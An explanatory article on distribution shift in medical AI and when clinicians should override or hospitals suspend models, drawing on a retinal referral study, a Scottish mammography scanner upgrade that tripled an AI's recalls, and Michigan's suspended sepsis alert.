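# Distribution shift as a reason for clinicians to override medical AI

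## What distribution shift is, and when it is a reason to override a model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Medical papers often call it dataset shift. Hospitals use such models to read scans, sort referrals by urgency and estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. A model's published accuracy applies only to patients, machines and working habits like those in its training data. Elsewhere, the model may be just as accurate or much less so. In either case, the screen often shows only a label or a risk score, with no sign that the patient or the image was unusual.

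A clinician who doubts a model's output can override it, which means setting it aside for that case and relying instead on another judgement, such as their own or a colleague's, or on a further test. A hospital can go further and suspend the model for some or all patients. Distribution shift can be a reason for either step, but how good a reason depends on how often the model and the clinician each err on the shifted cases.

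### How a model learns and how its data can change

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained a system to recommend how urgently a patient with eye symptoms needs a specialist. They used 14,884 three-dimensional retinal scans from 7,621 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, each paired with the right referral decision: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match such answers as closely as possible. Nobody writes in a rule about what fluid under a retina looks like, so the model can rely on any pattern that goes along with the right answer, whether or not it has to do with disease. The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of the 997 patients whom the team had kept out of training.

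All of those scans came from one maker's machine. When the team fed in scans of 116 patients from a second maker's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The system first draws a map of the tissues and then derives a referral from it, and the first stage had labelled the changed textures as extra layers of retina. This is called acquisition shift, which occurs when the equipment, software or protocol that produces the data changes, even if the patients have not. Retraining the first stage with 152 partly hand-marked scans from the new machine brought the error rate down to 3.4%.

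The patients can change too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives examples, and its supplement cites the studies behind them. In one example, the AUROC of a university hospital's model for predicting rheumatoid arthritis outcomes fell from 0.91 to 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Care presumably differed between the hospitals too, so the drop cannot be attributed to the patients alone.

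A change in how common the disease is can make a model's positive results less reliable, even if the model analyses each image exactly as before. Take a model that detects 80% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 89% of its positive results are right. In a screening programme where one person in twenty is sick, only 30% are. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found that such a change also makes a model's probability scores misleading and its cut-off for calling a case positive unsuitable. In their tests, adjusting the scores to an estimate of the new disease frequency cut errors by about a quarter on average, without any newly labelled images. This adjustment works only if the disease still looks the same in the images.

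The link between a finding and a disease sometimes changes. According to the supplement, older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, came back positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests come back positive in a variety of conditions. A model built on the old results would overestimate the chance of a heart attack when a newer test is positive. *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes two related problems, one where a disease appears differently in the body and one where annotators apply a label differently, and argues that neither can be corrected without strong assumptions about what changed.

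Some patients have conditions that the training data never contained. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed a contest in which teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight skin conditions. The test images included other conditions, for which the correct answer was a ninth category, "not trained". Of these images, the algorithms put 6% in that category, and the 25 best entries classified 47.1% as malignant. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain how a model can make such errors with high confidence. A model that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other because the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes them.

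*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that these kinds of change occur together more often than not, since a new hospital tends to bring new machines, patients and habits at once.

### The checklist in the Finlayson letter

Finlayson and colleagues group the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. For each cause, they list what frontline clinicians should report, what a hospital's AI governance committee should monitor, and how to respond.

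| Group | Examples of causes | What a clinician might notice | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New scanners or laboratory tests; new diagnostic codes; a records update that redefines a variable | Outputs that behave differently after an update or a new protocol | Check the outputs; correct the variable definitions; retrain |
| Population and setting | New patient groups; a move from specialist to community care; new treatments; seasons; new diseases | Patients unlike those the service usually sees; risk scores that run too high or too low for one group | Recalibrate the scores; retrain; deactivate the model for a time |
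| Behaviour | Payment rules that alter recorded diagnoses; new ordering habits; redefined diseases; reliance on the model itself | Changes in coding or in routine practice; their own lapses of vigilance | Retrain or redesign; teach users what the model is for |

Some of the causes would be hard for a clinician at the bedside to guess. One study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital starts ordering such a test routinely for everyone, risk scores can rise even though nobody is sicker. In another study, surgical ink beside a mole changed a melanoma detector's specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) by up to 40%.

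The letter also recommends two general habits for clinicians: noticing when the predictions differ from their own judgement, and asking whether their own practice is atypical or has recently changed. The second habit seems more useful, because a disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the clinician is wrong.

An item on the checklist is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Finlayson and colleagues count a mismatch as dataset shift only when it makes the model underperform. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term for any difference between the two sets of data that has an outside cause, whether or not it does harm, and that wider sense fits the evidence better. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals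 switched to the high-sensitivity troponin test, one of the letter's examples, and the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, they detected shifts when the number of two other blood tests performed there changed, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

### One patient or many

A clinician can recognise some shifts from a single case, such as a scan from an unfamiliar machine, a patient of a kind the service rarely sees, or ink on the skin. In the Moorfields study, De Fauw and colleagues trained five versions of the system's tissue-mapping stage. On scans from a second manufacturer's machine, the five versions produced strongly different maps of the same eye, and these differences were visible on the screen. Software can also try to detect such shifts by scoring how much an input differs from the training data.

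A change in disease frequency can't be detected from a single image, only by comparing a batch of recent cases with an earlier batch. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared batches by the model's outputs and by general features of the images. Comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in disease frequency but poorly for detecting changes of scanner. With batches of 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing image features detected at least 80% with every feature extractor except an untrained one. A committee that monitors only how often the model raises an alert would miss many equipment changes.

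The length of the window also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they pooled the whole period of the COVID-19 pandemic, but found one in April 2020 when they moved a 14-day window through the data. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, the lack of a visible difference between two datasets should not be taken to mean that no shift exists.

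Something unusual about one patient can justify overriding the model for that patient, but it is little evidence of how the model performs on others. A pattern across hundreds of patients can justify suspending the model, as when the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020, but it does not show which of today's outputs are wrong. Suspension also loses the outputs that are still right. Repairing the model can be better if someone has identified the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for a changed disease frequency may badly distort a model's scores if the real cause is a new scanner.

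The letter's advice to frontline clinicians mostly helps the hospital make its decision, since nearly every entry is a request to report something to the committee. A doctor with a patient waiting faces the narrower decision of whether to trust the model or their own judgment when the two disagree.

### When siding with the clinician helps

Suppose the question is yes or no, and suppose that clinician and model err independently, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither likelier nor less likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the model errs with probability *m* and the clinician with probability *c*, the clinician is right in this share of the disagreements:

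*m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *m*)]

The share exceeds one half exactly when *m* is larger than *c*, so siding with the clinician reduces errors only where the model has the higher error rate.

A flag, meaning a warning attached to a single case, can change this calculation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on unflagged cases the model errs 5% of the time and the clinician 12%. In 1,000 such cases, only the clinician is right in 44 and only the model is right in 114, so the clinician is right in about 28% of disagreements. Suppose that on flagged cases the model errs 30% of the time and the clinician 15%, since odd cases are harder for people too. In 1,000 of these, only the clinician is right in 255 and only the model is right in 105, so the clinician is right in about 71% of disagreements. A doctor would therefore do harm by always overriding the model on unflagged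 cases or never overriding it on flagged ones. A flag is useful to the extent that it separates cases where the model is more reliable from those where the clinician is.

Research on "learning to defer", the design of systems that pass some cases to a human expert, arrives at the same rule for individual cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag derived the rule that a system should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Chow's older rule has the model decline whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that this amounts to assuming the expert is equally accurate on every case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that deferring is useful only to the extent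 that the expert handles the case better than the model, so ambiguity alone is a poor reason to defer.

The clinician's error rate also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Whether a radiologist should override a model's reading of the same image could therefore depend on the time of day.

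The model's and the clinician's errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both. In a yes-or-no question, this doesn't move the crossing point, so the clinician is still right in most disagreements whenever *m* exceeds *c*. But it does make agreement weaker evidence that the shared answer is correct. If both were wrong in 100 of the 1,000 flagged cases, rather than the 45 that independence implies, they would disagree less often, and 13% of their shared answers would be wrong instead of 7%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, can produce this pattern. A clinician who reads the output first may repeat the model's mistake, and then no disagreement arises to prompt an override. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of mammography, where early studies suggested that computer-aided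 detection improved radiologists' performance, but some later analyses found that it made their performance worse.

Unequal harms move the crossing point. Godau and colleagues recommend judging decisions by expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its frequency and harm. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, treating the patient as possibly ill is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds one in eleven, about 9%. Suppose the invented error rates stay the same, half the patients are ill, and the clinician and the model each have the same error rate on ill patients as on well ones. A clinician who sees disease where the model reports none should then act on the suspicion even in an unflagged case, because the probability of disease is 28%, well above 9%. A clinician who sees nothing where the model reports disease should hesitate to dismiss the report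 even in a flagged case, since the model is right in 29% of such cases. These conclusions depend on the disease being common. If one patient in ten is ill, the 28% falls to 4%, and the suspicion in the unflagged case no longer justifies action.

In the Moorfields study, the case for overriding the system depended on the scanner, though the study's four referral options fit the yes-or-no formula only loosely. On the familiar scanner, the system's error rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight experts reading the same scans, so an expert gained nothing by habitually overriding it. On the second maker's scans, the system erred in 46.6% of cases, while five specialists, who also had clinical notes, erred in 1.7% to 3.4%, so a specialist would have lost almost nothing by ignoring the system.

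Even so, more than half of the referrals from the unfamiliar machine were right. De Fauw and colleagues measured an error rate of 16.4% on scans from a third maker's machine, which was also absent from training. That is worse than a good specialist and possibly better than a tired or inexperienced one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on data from elsewhere, but only about a quarter had their AUROC fall by 0.1 or more. Unfamiliar input can raise the chance of an error greatly or hardly at all.

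A model can also perform poorly on images from a hospital that supplied some of its training data. Barcelona's Hospital Clínic supplied training images for the skin contest, yet the median entry recognised on average only 49% of the cases of each condition in test images from Barcelona, even with the untrained conditions excluded. Combalia and colleagues also found that the algorithms beat 18 dermatologists on most of the conditions in the training data, so a low score alone does not justify overriding a model. On conditions absent from training, the dermatologists did better than the algorithms, which were nearly always wrong, but the dermatologists were still right only 26% of the time. When a clinician suspects such a condition, a biopsy or a second opinion may be better than replacing the model's answer with their own.

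## A scanner software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The UK's National Health Service offers women aged 50 to 71 a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each woman's images and a third settles disagreements. The service then either recalls her for further tests or invites her back at the next round. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) examined how Mia, a commercial AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, would have handled 55,916 screens from Grampian in north-east Scotland. All the images came from five X-ray units of the same model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers knew of no differences between the units at the start. During the three years covered by the data, four of the units received a software upgrade, after which Mia's recalls roughly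 tripled while the human readers' recalls changed little.

Nobody in the clinic saw Mia's output, because the study used stored images from 2016 to 2019. Kheiron, which employed some of the authors, ran the software and supplied the thresholds. But university researchers compared the results with the women's outcomes on a secure system that the company could not access.

### How a score becomes a recall

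Mia analyses two views of each breast and produces a single score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. It marks the woman for recall if her score reaches a threshold and clears her if it does not. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women. Kheiron's preset threshold was 0.1117.

Mia ranked the Grampian women well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the cancers that the screening service had found. However, the preset threshold was badly wrong for Grampian. In a test set of 45,444 screens, it marked 48.3% of women for recall, whereas the service had recalled about 5%. Mia caught 298 of the 303 cancers in that set, but only about one in 74 of the women it marked had cancer. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of the same women and caught 261 of the cancers.

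A high AUROC does not protect against this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises but the order stays the same, the AUROC is unchanged, yet many more women cross a fixed threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recall appears to depend on where a programme sets the threshold and how it settles disagreements, not on the algorithm.

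The machines are probably part of the explanation. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of scanner, including the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for Google's mammography system, which marked 10.9% of women for recall on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on the Lorad Selenia. Different women were screened on each model, so the scanners may not explain the whole difference, but two unrelated systems both marked too many women for recall on the newer model.

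### Tracing the jump to an upgrade

To reduce recalls, Kheiron used 16,204 Grampian screens to choose a new threshold of 0.2938 for the site. Recall at that threshold should have stayed fairly level from month to month, but each of four units had a sudden jump, and the timing differed between units.

The researchers then looked at the image headers, which record details of the patient, the machine and its software. They found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia had not changed. The fifth unit, a mobile one, never received the upgrade during the study.

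| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate, at the 0.2938 threshold | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity (share of other women cleared) | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, because a change in the women attending or in the season would have affected all the units at about the same time. The evidence that the upgrade did not harm the readers' performance is a little weaker, since only 66 cancers fell in the later period and a drop of a few points in sensitivity could have been missed. Still, the readers' results show no change like the one in Mia's.

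Nobody has established which feature of the images was responsible. The original study mentions only "several enhancements" in the upgrade that might affect the images. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe a change in sharpness that is hardly visible to the human eye. They also give the version responsible as 1.10, which conflicts with the original study. The original study is the better source for the version number because it used the headers of the images concerned.

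### What a reader of single cases could have noticed

Suppose Mia had been running live and a radiologist had been checking its recalls one at a time. Suppose also, in rounded figures close to Grampian's, that eight women in 1,000 have cancer, that Mia catches 90% of them, and that it recalls 10% of all women before the upgrade and 30% after. About 93% of Mia's recalls would be false alarms before the upgrade, and about 98% after. Finding nothing wrong on a recalled woman's images would be the usual result in both periods, so it would tell the radiologist almost nothing about whether the scanner had changed.

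Counting works much better, because among 200 women Mia would mark about 20 before the upgrade and 60 after it, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. But someone has to keep a separate count for each machine. If only one of five equally busy units has the new software, recall across the whole service rises from 10% to 14%, barely above Grampian's highest month before any upgrade. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites and found so much variation from week to week that they warn drift is difficult to detect in a population where cancer is rare.

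The radiologist would not have seen the scores rising, either. The score is not a standard output of the device, according to the evaluation plan for *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study (known as GEMINI) of a later version of Mia. Users see a decision to recall or not, with the suspicious regions outlined, but not whether a woman's score is just over the threshold or far above it.

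Someone who knew about the upgrade would have had reason to look harder before acting on Mia's recalls, but no reason to distrust its decisions not to recall. When all the scores rise, a recall becomes weaker evidence of cancer, while a decision not to recall becomes slightly stronger evidence that the woman is well, because fewer cancers fall below the threshold. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. Recalls would fall, which a busy service might welcome, and the missed cancers would be found only months or years later, when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screen.

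### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration here means choosing a new threshold without changing the model. Kheiron produced one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for images made before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images made after it. On the test set, which contained none of the screens used to choose the thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Its sensitivity also fell, from 98.3% (298 cancers detected) to 91.4% (277). For each additional cancer missed, about 760 fewer healthy women would have been recalled.

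Even so, 13.0% was more than double the first reader's rate. The UK programme accepts less than 9% from double reading with a third reader to settle disagreements. The researchers concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers, as Kheiron also advised. Mia did catch 16 more of the screen-detected cancers than the first reader. It also marked 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers that the service missed at screening and that were found before the next round.

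Recalibration requires data that a screening service cannot collect quickly. The data Kheiron used to set the thresholds included screens from 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 women whose next screen three years later was also clear. Too few cancers had accumulated after the upgrade to give a steady threshold, so the team supplied 35 more from one of the upgraded units. At Grampian's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 screens and 360 screens a week, the whole service takes about three months to find 35 cancers and well over a year to find 200. The figures of 13.0% and 91.4% therefore reflect recalibration with data that the service would not have had in the week after an upgrade.

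Other developers have used similar amounts of data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the developer chose each centre's threshold using 10,000 cases from that centre. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues considered letting hospitals adjust the threshold themselves, but thought many would lack the cases or the expertise to do it well. They suggested a national framework with shared, representative data.

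A faster way to set the threshold is to aim for a target recall rate instead of waiting to learn who had cancer. Kelly and colleagues did this in London with Google's system. They had set the first thresholds with data from around 2016. When the silent run began in late 2023, the system marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI then recalled 6.7% at the first service, against the reader's 4.7%, which met the target, and 10% at the second, against 4.7%, which did not. The system ranked cases as well in the live run as in the older data, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both, so the fault lay in the original thresholds.

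With this shortcut, you can't tell from the recall rate alone how many cancers the new threshold misses. If the AI's recalls have risen because more women are ill, pushing the rate back down is a mistake. Kelly and colleagues attributed the drift in London to several causes, including newer machines, readers who had become more selective and a different mix of cases.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested an algorithm on three devices and found that setting a separate threshold for each one cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Radiologists would still have had to discuss at least twice as many cases as under the programme's existing system.

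### Correcting the scores automatically

Another option is to keep the threshold and adjust the scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without knowing which women have cancer. Several of these researchers worked at Kheiron, but they tested the method on a simpler model than Mia.

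The method needs a reference set of scores from the scanner for which the threshold was chosen, and a set of recent scores from the changed scanner. It finds the share of recent scores that lie below each new score, then replaces the new score with the one that has the same share below it in the reference set. Grampian's two thresholds show roughly how large the adjustment is. If the same share of women score above 0.43 after the upgrade as scored above 0.27 before it, a new score of 0.43 becomes 0.27, and the old threshold works again.

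The researchers simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images from one scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted abruptly, and the correction soon restored it. They also tested their model on three makes of scanner absent from its training data. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a common summary of a test's accuracy, rose from 0.30 to 0.65 after correction on an IMS Giotto, but barely changed from about 0.6 on the Siemens and GE machines. The correction still helped on those two by restoring the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, but it reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

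The method needs far less data than a threshold based on known cancers. About 250 recent cases gave good results and 500 gave nearly the best possible, with a reference set of about 1,000. Roschewitz and colleagues note that many screening sites collect 500 cases within days. However, the method treats each scanner separately, and the average unit in Grampian handled only about 70 screens a week, so 250 cases would have taken three to four weeks. Even at busier sites, the correction would lag behind an upgrade. In the simulation, each week's correction used scores from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after an upgrade it was still matching scores from the old software.

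The method also makes two assumptions. One is that the disease is about as common as before. Because the correction keeps the share of women above the threshold nearly constant, it would cancel out a real rise in disease as well as a false one. This would do little harm in screening, since a rise in cancers from eight to ten per 1,000 women changes the overall recall rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The harm could be serious in a clinic where half the patients are ill.

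The correction also assumes that the model still ranks patients well. It never changes the order of the scores, so if an upgrade hides the features that distinguish cancers from healthy tissue, the correction will restore a normal-looking recall rate, but the wrong women will still be recalled. A hospital that watched only the recall rate would then believe it had solved the problem.

For these reasons, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that people can look for other causes. They also point out that changing an approved medical device's output without human checking would need a regulator's agreement in advance.

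### GEMINI: the same service in 2023

In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newer version of Mia in live use in Grampian between February and October 2023. The study covered 10,889 women. Because of the earlier finding, the service paused all changes to the scanners' hardware and software during the study.

By 2023 the scanners were running version 1.10 of their software. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the new study began, but the team lacked the time and the necessary approvals, so it used thresholds based on the old Grampian images. Mia marked 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that either natural variation or the newer scanner software could explain the rise. The difference is too small to show which, since the rates for individual units in the earlier study ranged from 11.9% to 15.5%,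 and the version of Mia had changed as well.

Clinicians also often overrode Mia in the live part of GEMINI. Two people read every mammogram without seeing Mia's output. When Mia marked a woman for recall but the routine reading did not, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the regions Mia had flagged outlined. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 additional cancers. They overrode Mia in the other 1,290 cases (96%), and most reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

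The readers' most common reason, given in 54% of the overrides, was that the woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Mia does not use earlier mammograms, so the readers were relying on evidence that the model lacked. This is a better reason to override than a general suspicion of the scanner, and it holds even when the scanner hasn't changed. In another 30% of the overrides, the readers judged the outlined region to be benign.

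The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is incomplete, so it is not yet known how many of those overrides were mistakes. Some probably were, because a cancer can be present even when a reader sees nothing in the outlined region. In the earlier study, Mia marked 15 of 56 interval cancers in which experts could see no lesion on the screening images even in hindsight, about twice as many as a 13% recall rate would catch by chance.

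The main workflow the team assessed combined this extra review with a simulation in which Mia replaced the second reader when neither Mia nor the first reader recommended recall. This workflow would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls and up to 31% less reading. Those gains depend on the threshold staying right. If a scanner upgrade had tripled Mia's recalls during the study, the senior readers would have had more than 4,000 extra cases to review instead of 1,345.

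### The College's appendix on updates

An appendix to the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), covers scanner and AI software updates, with Grampian as its first example. It reasonably concludes that a threshold may need calibrating for each software version and that hospitals should compare outputs from before and after an upgrade, but its account of the case is inaccurate. Researchers found the jump in recalls in stored data, whereas the appendix describes Mia as already in clinical use and says the clinical team noticed that recalls had tripled to nearly 50% after the upgrade. The figure of nearly 50% came from applying Kheiron's preset threshold to images from before and after the upgrade together, and the tripling appeared only under the first threshold fitted to Grampian.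 A hospital that took the appendix literally might expect its own staff to notice such a change during routine work.

The appendix's other example concerns an update to the AI itself, a tool that measures nodules in chest scans. An audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit was possible because a hospital can run two versions of an AI on one stored scan. A scanner upgrade is harder to check, since nobody would X-ray healthy women a second time just to compare software. A hospital could in principle apply the new processing to old raw images, but Mackenzie and colleagues report that services rarely keep those for long. De Vries and colleagues suggest testing with realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects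 that a service can X-ray before and after an upgrade.

Pausing scanner updates, as GEMINI did for seven months, would be much harder across a whole country. According to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, GEMINI supports the coming EDITH trial, which will evaluate AI at screening sites throughout the UK. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. The image header has a standard place for the version number, but each manufacturer records the image processing details in a different place, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers. Manufacturers' release notes do not always list every change. Some updates cannot be reversed, so a hospital that discovers the problem afterwards may have to suspend the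 AI until someone recalibrates it.

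## A sepsis alert switched off when the patients changed

The shift at the University of Michigan Hospital in spring 2020 came from a change in patients, rather than in scanners as in Grampian. The hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, to warn staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Every 15 or 20 minutes the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 or more set off an alert. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, its AI committee suspended the alerts. Nurses had said the volume of alerts felt "untenable", according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation.

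*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to distribution shift, because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the letter's authors, chaired the committee. The explanation is plausible, but the later study by Singh and others counted the alerts without checking how many were correct.

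### The alert counts

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) used the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied the threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
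|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Part of the rise in the last column is harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already risen, although there were slightly fewer alerts than the week before.

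Cancelled operations cannot explain the whole change. If 3,525 patients who never triggered an alert had left and nothing else had happened, the share would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, patients whose records looked more like sepsis, or changes in how staff tested and treated them. Most of the larger hospitals had a rise, while the smaller hospitals varied.

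### How a new disease raises the scores

The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The weights reflect how often each item occurred with sepsis in the training data. If a new disease leads to the same items in patients' records, their scores rise even though the weights haven't changed.

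A hypothetical example shows how fever can become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis when the patients change. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have bacterial sepsis, and that 40 of these have a fever, as do 95 of the other 950. A patient with a fever then has a 30% chance of bacterial sepsis. Now suppose that 200 COVID-19 patients, 140 of them with a fever and none with bacterial sepsis, replace 200 patients without sepsis, 20 of whom had a fever. The number of patients with a fever rises from 135 to 255, but only 40 of them have bacterial sepsis, so the chance falls to 16%. The model still gives fever the weight that suited the earlier patients.

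Some of the extra alerts were correct, however, because a virus can cause sepsis too. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis linked to the virus in 28.2% of infected inpatients at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first three months, a third of the patients with virus-linked sepsis died.

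An alert for such a patient could correctly identify sepsis and still be of little use. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so the response might not suit COVID-19. They also note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. The committee therefore had a reason to suspend the alerts even without proof that they had become less accurate.

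### Weak accuracy before the pandemic

The model had already performed poorly at Michigan before COVID-19, in a test covering close to 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain those results. In the university news article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in nearly one stay in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff had usually begun treating the patients with sepsis in good time anyway. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 183, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

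Singh gave Malcom two reasons for the gap between the hospital's figure and Epic's, both about how Epic had labelled sepsis in the training data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, and a model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised.

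Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after staff first ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The hospital and the model were the same in all three calculations, so distribution shift does not explain the fall. Some of the fall may come from having less information early in the stay, but the model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected infection.

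Distribution shift may still explain part of the gap with Epic's own figures, because Epic developed the model on data from three organisations, none of them Michigan. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. But even if the patient mix had returned to normal after the first wave, the hospital would still have had a weak model.

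### What happened to the model

The suspension was temporary. Kamran and colleagues describe alerts at a score of 6 as current practice at Michigan. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems used the first version of the model for live alerts until the second replaced it. The paper's Michigan data on the second version begin in November 2024.

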